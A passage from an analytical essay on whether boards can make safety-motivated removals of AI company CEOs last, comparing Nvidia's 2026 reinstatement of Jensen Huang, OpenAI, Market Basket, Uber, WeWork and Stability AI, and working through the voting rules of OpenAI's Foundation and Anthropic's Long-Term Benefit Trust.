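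Huang's departure is better described as forced. The board accepted his resignation three days after expressing confidence in him, and it later gave staff its reasons for acting. Even if Huang chose to go, the directors kept him out against his wishes on November 17, so their vote six days later still reinstated him.

### What the share price did

Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% at the open on November 12 and closed 4.3% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Rival chipmakers AMD and Broadcom each rose more than 5%, so investors seem to have expected them to benefit.

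The market's reaction to the refusal on November 17 can't be separated from its reaction to Nvidia's record results, which the company published at the same time. The shares rose 5.2% in after-hours trading, as Condon and Chan (2026) reported in *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO*, then fell for the rest of the week. On November 23 they closed 31.5% higher, their biggest one-day gain since 2003, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

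The table subtracts the change in the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index with many technology companies. The middle row uses a price of about $125 for November 20, calculated from the closing price and percentage gain in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026).

| Period | Nvidia | Nasdaq Composite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 (resignation announced) | −4.3% | −0.4% | about −4 points |
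| November 13 to 20 (includes the refusal) | about −25% | −11% | about −14 points |
| November 23 (reinstatement) | +31.5% | +6.5% | +25 points |

This adjustment is cruder than an event study's. It assumes that Nvidia normally moves one for one with the index. Nvidia is also large enough to move the index. Investors were also worried that week about how much AI companies were borrowing and about the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, so Huang's absence explains only part of the middle row.

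Nvidia lost about 5% from the close on November 11 to the close on November 23, almost exactly as much as the Nasdaq, so the exit and the return roughly canceled out for anyone who held the shares throughout. But some of the damage came earlier. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) reports that the stock fell 12.75% in the five trading days to November 13, while the main indexes rose. That period began just after Huang admitted the affair.

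The 25-point gain probably overstates how much investors valued Huang's leadership, because they also learned that day that the government saw no security risk in his return, which made a long legal fight for Nvidia less likely. But the directors had watched the stock lose a quarter of its value in six trading days, and that put pressure on them whatever the exact cause.

### President Trump's part

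When Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation, President Donald Trump, who has no vote on the company's board, proposed Tim Cook of Apple as the replacement. That Sunday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a wholesale cleanup at Nvidia. A day later, Trump said he "would not mind" seeing Huang back.

By the end of that week, Trump had decided to help Huang return, despite concerns in his security agencies. He asked Vice President JD Vance to speak to Huang and work with the board, according to *New York Times* reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials spent the weekend planning and gave the company assurances. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a report by the news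 site Semafor that Trump dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Trump would not confirm the call, but Huamani and Madhani's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

Nvidia acknowledged that its board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and said the board was therefore confident that Huang's return posed no security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). According to Trump, the attorney general had also confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

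These assurances gave the directors a respectable reason to change their minds, at least if they had feared that their CEO would face criminal charges. But the assurances came from officials who wanted a particular outcome, and they came before the board's own investigators had finished. They also had no bearing on whether Huang had been honest with the directors, which was the concern Jones had cited to the staff.

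OpenAI's directors faced a supplier, investors and employees. Nvidia's directors also faced a government that decides which chips the company may sell to China and was investigating whether banned chips had reached Chinese buyers. A government could just as well support a removal, especially if it shared the board's fears about safety, but a board would be unwise to count on that. Trump's position changed within days, and his treasury secretary had publicly taken the opposite one.

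### Critics and defenders of the board

Many governance experts condemned the reversal. Charles Elson, formerly of the University of Delaware, saw "a total lack of backbone", and Peter Jaworski of Georgetown University asked what limits the board could now place on Huang's behavior. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, who wrote the Fortune article with Tian, called on the whole board to resign. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*, collected these views and cited a Bloomberg report that the directors had not consulted the company's senior managers. Patel (2026), in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job*, argued that investors can't price in a board that doesn't do its job.

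Jesse Fried of Harvard, who with Reiter had warned about self-appointed mission guardians, defended the directors. He said in *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026) that a board's job is to generate long-term value for shareholders, and that the market's reaction suggested this board had served them well. The two sides disagree about what a board is for, so both can be right about the facts. Fried's standard would count against almost any safety-motivated removal of a successful CEO at an ordinary company.

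Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, pointed to a more practical failure. The board had no succession plan, at a company where as many as 60 people reported directly to Huang. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026) had described the problem ten months earlier. Kress steadied the business, but she was an interim leader, and Jones said the board would not rush the search. Every bad day in the market therefore strengthened the case for the only candidate who could start immediately.

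The Nvidia case gives boards less reason to rely on evidence of dishonesty. Such evidence may well make directors more willing to act, but Nvidia's CEO publicly admitted serious mistakes and still returned once investors and the president wanted him back.

### Market Basket, twice

Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, has dismissed the same chief executive twice. The Demoulas family owns it, and in 2014 one side of the family held 50.5% of the shares and controlled the board. That June the board dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, who belonged to the other side, and put two outsiders in charge.

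Demoulas was very popular with the company's roughly 25,000 employees, who had no union but received generous bonuses and a share of the profits. Drivers and warehouse workers stopped supplying the 71 stores, and fresh food ran out. Many customers joined the protest by shopping elsewhere, and some taped receipts from rival supermarkets to Market Basket's windows. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire helped with the negotiations. After nine weeks, Demoulas and his relatives agreed to buy the other side's shares for more than $1.5 billion, and he went back to work.

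The revolt reduced the company's value to its owners every day, but Demoulas returned because his side bought a controlling stake. Members of a mission board have no such stake to sell, so a similar revolt against them could succeed only if they gave in or resigned, as happened at OpenAI.

By 2025 Demoulas owned about 28% of Market Basket, and his three sisters together owned about 60%. He had fallen out with them and with the board. In May the directors suspended him, two of his children and several senior managers, accusing him of resisting oversight and planning to disrupt the business. His side called the accusations a cover for a takeover. After mediation failed, the board dismissed him in September and asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to confirm that the dismissal was valid.

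The directors started with a legal advantage, because a Delaware board doesn't ordinarily have to prove misconduct to dismiss an officer. Demoulas's best hope in court was to show that the vote was defective or that the directors had acted in bad faith. Even if he had won on procedure, his sisters would still have held most of the shares.

This time the stores stayed open and there was no general walkout. At the end of 2025, seven months after his suspension, Demoulas had still not returned to his job.

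Several things had changed since 2014, and it is impossible to tell from one company which mattered most. The majority owners did not want to sell. The board had suspended both Demoulas and the managers most likely to organize a protest, and familiar executives ran the stores in their place. It also promised to keep the bonuses, profit-sharing and low prices. In 2014 employees had feared that the new leaders would drain the company of cash, so they were defending their own pay as well as Demoulas.

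The suspension is the most useful example here for other boards. It removed Demoulas's authority while the directors investigated, and it gave staff more than three months to see that the company could run without him. In contrast, OpenAI's directors tried to settle the matter in one Friday video call. A suspension could still fail at an AI company, because researchers can find new jobs faster than supermarket workers can and a rival may offer to hire the CEO before it ends.

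### Founders who did not return

Three well-known founders of technology companies left under pressure and did not return. In each case the company needed money, and the people who could supply it had lost faith in the founder.

Travis Kalanick led the ride-hailing company Uber through months of scandal in 2017, including complaints that managers had ignored sexual harassment. That June, five large investors who together held about 40% of the votes demanded his resignation, and he resigned within a day. The investors could not simply outvote him, because he and his allies also held a large block. But Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, and Kalanick would have struggled to raise more money while in conflict with its main shareholders.

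More than 1,000 of Uber's roughly 14,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return, about 7% compared with 91% at OpenAI. No company had offered to hire all of Uber's employees, and many of them had themselves suffered from the scandals. Uber had no permanent successor ready either, and a committee of executives ran it for two months until Dara Khosrowshahi took over.

Kalanick remained a director. Benchmark, an investor, sued to remove him from the board, and he appointed two new directors without consulting the rest of the board. The struggle faded after the Japanese investor SoftBank bought a large stake in early 2018. The deal also eliminated the shares with extra votes. Leaving a removed founder on the board was risky, but Kalanick had too little support from investors to come back.

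Adam Neumann had more formal power, because his shares in WeWork, an office-rental company, carried enough extra votes to give him a majority. In 2019 WeWork tried to list its shares, and potential investors balked at its losses and at Neumann's control. The company, recently valued at $47 billion, was running out of cash. SoftBank, its largest backer, turned against him. In September he agreed to step down and give up his voting majority, and two senior executives became joint CEOs.

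SoftBank then rescued the company and offered Neumann a package worth up to about $1.7 billion, most of it for his shares. Staff did not campaign for his return, and thousands were about to lose their jobs. In 2024 he tried and failed to buy WeWork out of bankruptcy. Neumann's case shows that a founder with most of the votes can still lose the job if keeping it would mean controlling a worthless company.

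Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, is the only AI developer of the three. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. He said he held a majority of the votes and had made the decision himself, to work on decentralized AI. But the investment firm Coatue had called for his resignation months earlier, the company was short of money, and leading researchers behind Stable Diffusion had already left. Two insiders took over temporarily, and new investors and a new CEO arrived that June.

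Researchers' ability to quit protected the CEO at OpenAI, but departures from Stability AI weakened its CEO's position. An AI company's staff therefore will not necessarily support its founder.

Removals have also lasted at healthy companies, usually when the CEO was a hired manager. In 2010 HP forced out Mark Hurd, whose expense claims had hidden his relationship with a contractor, and in 2005 Boeing removed Harry Stonecipher over an affair that broke the company's code of conduct, as Tian recounts. Neither came back, though HP lost a talented executive when Oracle hired Hurd within weeks. If HP's board had removed Hurd because it feared he was dangerous to the public, his quick move to another technology company would have defeated much of the purpose.

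### Research on returning chief executives

Most research on returning CEOs concerns people who had been away for years. The best-known example is Steve Jobs, whom Apple forced out in 1985 and took back in 1997. Bingham and colleagues (2020), in *Boomerang CEOs*, compared 167 returning CEOs at S&P 1500 companies with CEOs who had served only once. Yearly stock returns averaged about 10% lower under the returning CEOs. The researchers suggest that industries change while former leaders are away, so their methods no longer fit when they come back.

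That explanation can't apply to someone who was away for five or 12 days. Some of the poor results could also reflect the condition of the companies, because a board that brings back a leader from a decade ago often has a struggling business and no better candidate. OpenAI and Nvidia were growing rapidly when they took their leaders back. So the 10% figure is no reason to expect Altman's or Huang's return to hurt shareholders.

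The more important effect of a quick reversal is that it weakens the board's authority. At OpenAI, most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left. Nvidia's directors stayed, but Huang and the investors and officials who pressed them now know that they gave way once. The failed attempt has raised k in the dismissal rule, because another attempt to remove Huang would need either much stronger evidence or a change in who supported him.

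A failed removal can still lead to some extra oversight, as it did for a time at OpenAI. Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls while Huang was away, and its investigation continued after he returned. Both strengthen the board, but only if directors are willing to use them against a CEO they could not keep out.

### What separates the cases

Access to money fits these outcomes better than formal voting power does. Kalanick, Neumann and Mostaque left after losing the support of the people whose money their companies needed, even though Neumann and Mostaque held voting majorities. Altman and Huang kept that support, and Altman returned even though OpenAI's directors had enough votes to remove him. At Market Basket in 2014, staff and customers could cut off the company's income.

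Market Basket in 2025 is the most encouraging case for a safety board, because the directors removed the leader of a healthy company who had once inspired a revolt. But the majority owners supported them. A mission board that removes the head of a thriving AI company would probably have to do so against its investors' wishes, and none of these boards did that and made the removal last.

Seven famous cases are a biased sample. Journalists write most about popular founders and dramatic reversals, and few people outside an industry remember its ordinary forced exits. Nobody has systematically counted reversals, but they appear to be rare, so most forced exits probably last. The sample also leaves out boards that considered removing a powerful founder but decided against it. Those boards may have faced the strongest founders, in which case the recorded attempts make removal look easier than it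 is.

| Case | Votes | Stated reason | Successor | Staff | Investors | Government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Nonprofit's directors | Lack of candor | Two interim CEOs in three days | About 91% threatened to leave | Pressed for return | No known part | Back within five days |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Dispersed shareholders | Personal conduct; lack of candor | Interim CEO, no succession plan | Many signed a petition for return | Shares slumped; some pressed for return | President pressed for return | Back after 12 days |
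| Market Basket, 2014 | Rival side of the family, 50.5% | New leadership | Two outsiders | Stopped deliveries | Majority owners sold their shares | Two governors helped with talks | Back after nine weeks |
| Market Basket, 2025 | Three sisters, about 60% | Resisting oversight; planning disruption | Familiar executives | No general walkout | Majority owners backed the board | No known part | Still out at the end of 2025 |
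| Uber, 2017 | Split between founder and investors | Need for new leadership | Committee, then an outsider | About 7% signed a petition for return | Demanded resignation | No direct part | Did not return |
| WeWork, 2019 | Founder had a majority | Founder had become a distraction | Two insiders | No campaign for return | Main backer turned against founder | No direct part | Did not return |
| Stability AI, 2024 | Founder said he had a majority | To work on decentralized AI | Two insiders, then an outsider | Leading researchers had left | One had called for resignation | No known part | Did not return |

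## Who can remove the leaders of AI companies today

Since OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman, both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed the rules on who chooses their directors. At each company, a body with a public mission can now elect most or all of the board. The founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, and Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Removing the leader of any of these companies depends on how many directors would vote for it, who could replace those directors, and who could change the rules.

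### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI negotiated the terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware because they supervise charities. Under the agreement with California, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, as Stokel-Walker explains, and investors elect none of them.

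The nonprofit has about as much formal power as it had in 2023. Its directors choose their own successors, and the commercial board can dismiss the CEO by a simple majority unless OpenAI's rules require a larger one. But many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would be supervising themselves.

Suppose the Foundation has nine directors, and seven of them, including Altman, make up the whole commercial board. Four of his six colleagues on the commercial board must vote to dismiss him. If only three are willing, they can go to the Foundation's board, where the two directors who sit only on that board can give them a majority of five. The Foundation can then replace the commercial directors who refused. This power reduces the number of willing colleagues needed from four to three. If five of the nine Foundation directors had no seat on the commercial board,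 the number would fall to zero, because those five would be a majority on their own.

OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a Foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Both can hear what the Foundation's other directors hear, but neither owes a duty to the commercial company's shareholders.

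The Foundation also owns 26% of OpenAI. If a dismissal cut the company's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would have $26 billion less for its charitable work. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that directors who sit on both boards would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". But she thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

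The commercial directors also have an unusual legal duty to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. In the dismissal rule, that would remove the CEO's profits from the calculation and leave only the harm to outsiders. But a CEO's lawyers could argue that a dismissal is a question of management, not safety or security. The 2023 dispute mixed safety with ordinary complaints about Altman's honesty, and a similar mixture would make it hard to say which duty applied.

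### Stopping a release instead of a CEO

Directors worried about a particular model may not need to dismiss anyone. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit, can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Delaying a release by a month costs far less than replacing a CEO and is easier to reverse.

This power has a practical weakness because the committee has to learn about a problem from people who work for the CEO, and has to act after the CEO has approved the release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then the CEO or someone the CEO designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee is never told about a model, it can't halt the release. Murati's testimony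 suggests this nearly happened with an earlier internal review.

However, the committee's power could make it easier to justify dismissing a CEO later. If a CEO released a model against the committee's written order, directors could point to a provable offense, which is easier to act on than a forecast of danger.

### Anthropic's five kinds of stock

Anthropic has divided control more finely. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83, as Anthropic (2026) announced the day before. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, describes what each class can do.

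| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
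| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three even if every ordinary shareholder votes against them. Selling more Class A stock doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1% (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The two largest outside holders, Amazon and Google, can't vote in these elections. Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

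Anthropic's seven founders include its CEO, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair. A majority of the founders still at the company decides how the group votes, so while all seven remain, the CEO needs the support of three others. If the founders can't form a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, who then decide the election.

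The Trust is a separate body with five seats. Its trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic. One seat was empty when the company listed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, names the four trustees: Neil Shah, a global health expert who chairs the Trust; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and appoint new trustees by majority vote.

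Investors can't remove the trustees. According to Popular AI, the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise and choose directors. If they want a new CEO, they have to find four directors who will vote for one.

### Counting the votes on Anthropic's board

Four votes are the smallest majority on a board of seven. When all seven directors attend, the Trust's four can dismiss the CEO only if they all agree or if one of the other three joins them.

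The Trust's fourth board seat has often been empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held the Trust's other three seats in October 2026, and Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth in May. The Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, held the remaining three seats on the board. Narasimhan had joined only in April, and Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, so directors elected by the Trust were an actual majority for just a few weeks between those months.

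The table applies Delaware's default rules, under which a quorum is a majority of board seats and a decision requires a majority of the directors present. It assumes that empty seats count in the total used to calculate the quorum, which is how lawyers usually read the statute.

| Trust seats filled | Who attends | Votes needed | What the Trust's directors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | All seven directors | 4 | All four, or three and one other director |
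| Four | Everyone except the Amodeis | 3 | Any three of the four |
| Three | All six directors | 4 | All three and one other director |
| Three | Everyone except the Amodeis | 3 | All three |
| Three | Only the Trust's directors | No valid meeting | At least one other director to attend |

The last row matters most. With one Trust seat empty, the other three directors could prevent a vote by staying away. If they attended and the vote split three to three, the motion would fail. Before the listing, the charter let the CEO break ties unless the CEO had a conflict of interest, but that makes no difference here because a tie already leaves the CEO in the job.

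A rough calculation shows how much one seat is worth. Suppose each Trust director has an 80% chance of supporting a dismissal, Razavi has a 50% chance, the Amodeis are opposed, and everyone attends and decides independently. With four Trust directors, the chance that all four vote for it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. There is another 41% chance that exactly three do, in which case Razavi decides. The chance of dismissal is therefore

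0.41 + (0.41 × 0.5) = 61%.

With one seat empty, all three Trust directors and Razavi must agree, and the chance falls to 0.8³ × 0.5, or 26%. Filling the vacancy therefore more than doubles the chance of dismissal in this example, even if no director's opinion of the CEO changes. Directors talk to one another, so their votes won't be independent, and the true chances could be higher or lower.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director chosen by investors. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the Trust's four directors could not have approved those matters alone. A private agreement listed the matters, and outsiders could not tell whether dismissing the CEO was one of them. By September 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule, according to loops. If Anthropic's current charter or bylaws did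 require five votes to dismiss the CEO, the Trust's four directors would need the vote of a director the Trust hadn't elected.

### The seat that employees can decide

The Trust can remove the directors in three of its four seats and elect replacements if they refuse to dismiss the CEO. The fourth seat belongs to a "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for that seat, or the Trust's decision to remove the director without alleging misconduct. Anthropic's employees then vote on the question, 凤凰网 reports.

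Employees' Class E stock appears to exist largely for votes like this one. The co-founders can't hold any, so they can't vote directly. But Daniela Amodei, the CEO's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which can start the process. Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's rule that this committee be independent. It counts as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The exemption allows Amodei to help judge the Trust's choices. In Guo and Masulis's study, taking the CEO off the nominating committee was one of the two rule changes that made boards more willing to dismiss the CEO.

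If three of the Trust's four directors on a full board want a new CEO, but the fourth and the founders' three directors don't, the vote fails three to four. If the reluctant Trust director holds an ordinary Trust seat, the trustees can appoint a replacement and the board can vote again. If that director holds the designated seat, the committee can object, and the staff then decide whether the director stays. By then the CEO will know what the Trust is trying to do and will have had time to speak to the people voting.

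OpenAI's employees had no vote, so they had to threaten to resign. At Anthropic, employees could decide the matter by a formal vote, at least if the decisive director holds the designated seat. This might help a removal as well as prevent one, because a trust that won the vote would have evidence of employees' support before the dismissal, which OpenAI's directors never had. But most employees would know less about the danger than the trustees did, and much of their wealth would be in the company's shares.

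Even if the board dismissed Dario Amodei, the dismissal might not last. He would remain a director, and the founders could keep electing him. If the board had dismissed him by four votes to three, he would need only one of the four to change sides to get his job back. The Trust could replace a wavering director in an ordinary seat before that happened, but to replace one in the designated seat, it would again depend on the committee or the staff.

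### What could end the Trust

Before the listing, Anthropic's investors had the override that Fried and Reiter describe, but the company never disclosed how large a majority it required.

The override was not in the company's charter. Loops found that the version in force in September 2026 let the Trust's special stock become ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes of stock agreed. From an earlier version, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had drawn a similar conclusion, which it said seemed "crazy". Loops infers that the override must be in the Trust's founding agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

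The listing made an override by investors alone much less plausible. If an override counts general votes, investors can't reach half without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of those votes. Investors would have a chance only if the override counted shares in some other way, such as by each share's claim on profits.

The founders and employees now look like a greater threat to the Trust than investors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That may be a bigger obstacle to removing the CEO over safety than an investor override would be. Investors care mainly about returns and might accept a capable successor. The founders include the CEO and the CEO's sister, and employees are the group most likely to feel loyal to both.

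The founders probably can't rewrite the charter by themselves. Delaware law ordinarily requires the board to propose a change before shareholders vote on it, and gives a class of stock a separate vote on changes that would damage its rights. The Trust's directors could refuse to propose the change, and the Trust could vote against it if it were proposed anyway. But the founders can block almost any amendment the Trust wants, including one that would give it a fifth director or remove the employees' vote.

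| Rule | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust's seats | Four of seven since February 2026 | Four of seven, one with the extra check |
| Founders' seats | Common shareholders elected two directors | Founders' share decides three |
| Investors' seat | Preferred shareholders elected one director | No separate seat |
| 61% rule | In earlier charters, gone by September 2026 | Lapsed |
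| Power to overrule the Trust | A large majority of shareholders, size undisclosed | Founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading |

Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share disappears and the board divides into three groups that serve three-year terms, so ordinary shareholders will need several years to replace the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but at present its power is weakest when it comes to removing a founder.

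Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support that. They have experience in central banking, public health, national security and physics, but none built a career in AI safety. They could hire experts, but they would have to decide whom to believe. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

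### Money after the listing

Contested removals have tended to fail when the people who could supply money or labor wanted the old leader back. Anthropic's board is in a far better financial position than OpenAI's was in 2023. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale. Mowshowitz reports that the company already had $131 billion on hand.

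Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments in the 12 months after September 2026. At that rate, the two sums would last roughly three and a half years, ignoring revenue and other costs. The payments will probably rise, since Anthropic has made about $900 billion of commitments over a longer period, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Still, angry investors couldn't bankrupt the company within a few months by refusing to put in more money.

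Suppliers that hold non-voting shares in Anthropic also have leverage through their contracts. The private sale brought in seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, and five of them already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Google will provide another $10 billion of financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions, and AMD will provide up to $2.5 billion if Anthropic meets certain milestones. Other contracts determine what happens if Anthropic falls behind on rent. Zinner notes that these rights aren't evidence that any supplier has put pressure on the company. But a supplier that disliked a leader's dismissal could hold Anthropic to every condition in its contracts.

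The listing also gave Anthropic a daily share price. Reuters reported before the sale that the company expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. In Farah and Li's study, share prices fell by an average of 3.4% after boards dismissed successful CEOs. At that valuation, the same fall would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $51 billion. The trustees own none of those shares and don't need shareholders' votes to keep their positions. But the directors they elect have reputations at other companies to consider. Narasimhan, for example, is chief executive of the drug maker Novartis.

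### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has no mission board. It is a Delaware corporation, as its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) confirms, so its directors can dismiss the CEO, Sundar Pichai. Two directors, the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Directors who dismissed Pichai against the founders' wishes could expect to lose their seats. If the founders supported the dismissal, Pichai would not have enough votes to resist it.

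Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is easier to remove than any of the CEOs. He runs a subsidiary and reports to Pichai, who could replace him without asking shareholders. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it more independence from Google, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. Alphabet's leaders could therefore remove Hassabis quickly over a safety concern, but they could also remove him for being too cautious.

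At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is CEO, chairs the board and controls about 60% of the shareholder votes, so in practice the directors can remove him only if he agrees to go. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending his shares' extra votes, but he has voted the proposals down.

Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. Before the merger, SpaceX told US regulators that he controlled nearly four-fifths of its votes. Its directors could limit his authority over xAI or appoint someone else to lead it, but only as long as he allowed them to.

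### Formal power at five companies

OpenAI's board is the only one of the five publicly known to have dismissed its chief executive, and it did so before the restructuring. The table leaves out pressure from staff, suppliers and governments, which can affect a removal at any of these companies.

| Company and CEO | Who can dismiss the CEO | Who can replace those people | Who could formally undo it | Has it been tried? |
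|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | Majority of the commercial board | The Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | The commercial board, or the Foundation by replacing it | Yes, in 2023 under the old structure; reversed within five days |
| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | Four of seven directors, under Delaware's default rule | The Trust for four seats, with a check on one; the founders for three | One director who changes sides after a 4–3 vote; possibly founders and employees acting against the Trust | No known attempt |
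| Alphabet: Sundar Pichai | Majority of the board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Page and Brin, by electing a new board | No known attempt |
| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | Majority of the board | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | No known attempt |
| SpaceX: Elon Musk | The board, in practice only with Musk's consent | Musk | Musk | No known attempt |

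## Designs that could make removal credible

To make a removal last, a board needs directors the CEO did not choose, evidence it can show others, a successor, and enough money and staff to get through the next few months. Each design below supplies some of these. Ordinary companies already use a few of the designs, but no AI company is known to have relied on any of them in a removal that lasted.

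### Directors whom the CEO did not choose

Guo and Masulis's study of the stock exchange rules suggests that boards get tougher when the CEO has no part in choosing directors. A strict version of this arrangement for an AI company would let an outside body, such as a panel of retired judges, choose the directors from a list that the company did not help write.

Anthropic's Trust is partly independent of the company, because the trustees choose their own colleagues. But the company picked the first five, and Zinner reports that the trustees must give the board's nominating committee, on which the CEO's sister sits, advance notice of appointments. OpenAI's board seems less independent, since Gioino writes that Altman himself selected its current members.

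Long fixed terms would help too, because a trustee who needs colleagues' votes every year has a reason to avoid unpopular opinions. A single six-year term would remove that reason. Anthropic's first five trustees served one-year terms, and only Neil Shah was still there when the company listed, though nothing suggests that anyone pushed the others out.

Central banks provide some distant evidence for long terms. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found higher inflation in developing countries that replaced their central bank governors more often. Governments with high inflation may also fire more governors, so the turnover isn't necessarily the cause.

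Directors also need their own staff and lawyers, because otherwise they depend on the CEO's employees to investigate the CEO. Fried and Reiter understand that the Trust receives a modest amount from Anthropic to cover its expenses. A one-time payment of $500 million, about 0.4% of what Anthropic expects to keep from its listing and private share sale, would provide $20 million a year for investigators and legal advice if invested at 4%. The payment should be in cash, because a fund full of Anthropic shares would lose value on the day the directors dismissed the CEO.

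The financial cost is therefore minor. A bigger problem is that founders usually write the charter and have little reason to give outsiders power over their jobs. Outsiders can also be wrong, and if nobody can replace them, a company could end up with a board like Ben & Jerry's, which pursued its own idea of the mission until the owner dismantled the board.

### The investor override

An investor override is meant to prevent that. The legal advisers to Anthropic's Trust described the original version in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees could change the Trust's terms together with stockholders or, until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, with directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the terms without the trustees' consent, which the advisers called a "failsafe". The required majority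 was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic's listing has probably changed who can use this power, but the argument over whether mission boards should be subject to an investor override applies to any company.

Fried and Reiter expect an override to work mainly by making directors more careful. They think that if humanity really were at risk, a large majority of investors would be unlikely to object strongly, and those who did might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. They concede that the override also makes a timid board more likely.

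Critics think the override weakens the board exactly when profit is at stake. Directors don't need special powers to do things investors like. Fried told Gioino that if investors really dislike what the guardians are planning, "I expect the guardians will back off". He meant this as a defense of the override, but investors would really dislike the removal of a successful CEO for safety reasons.

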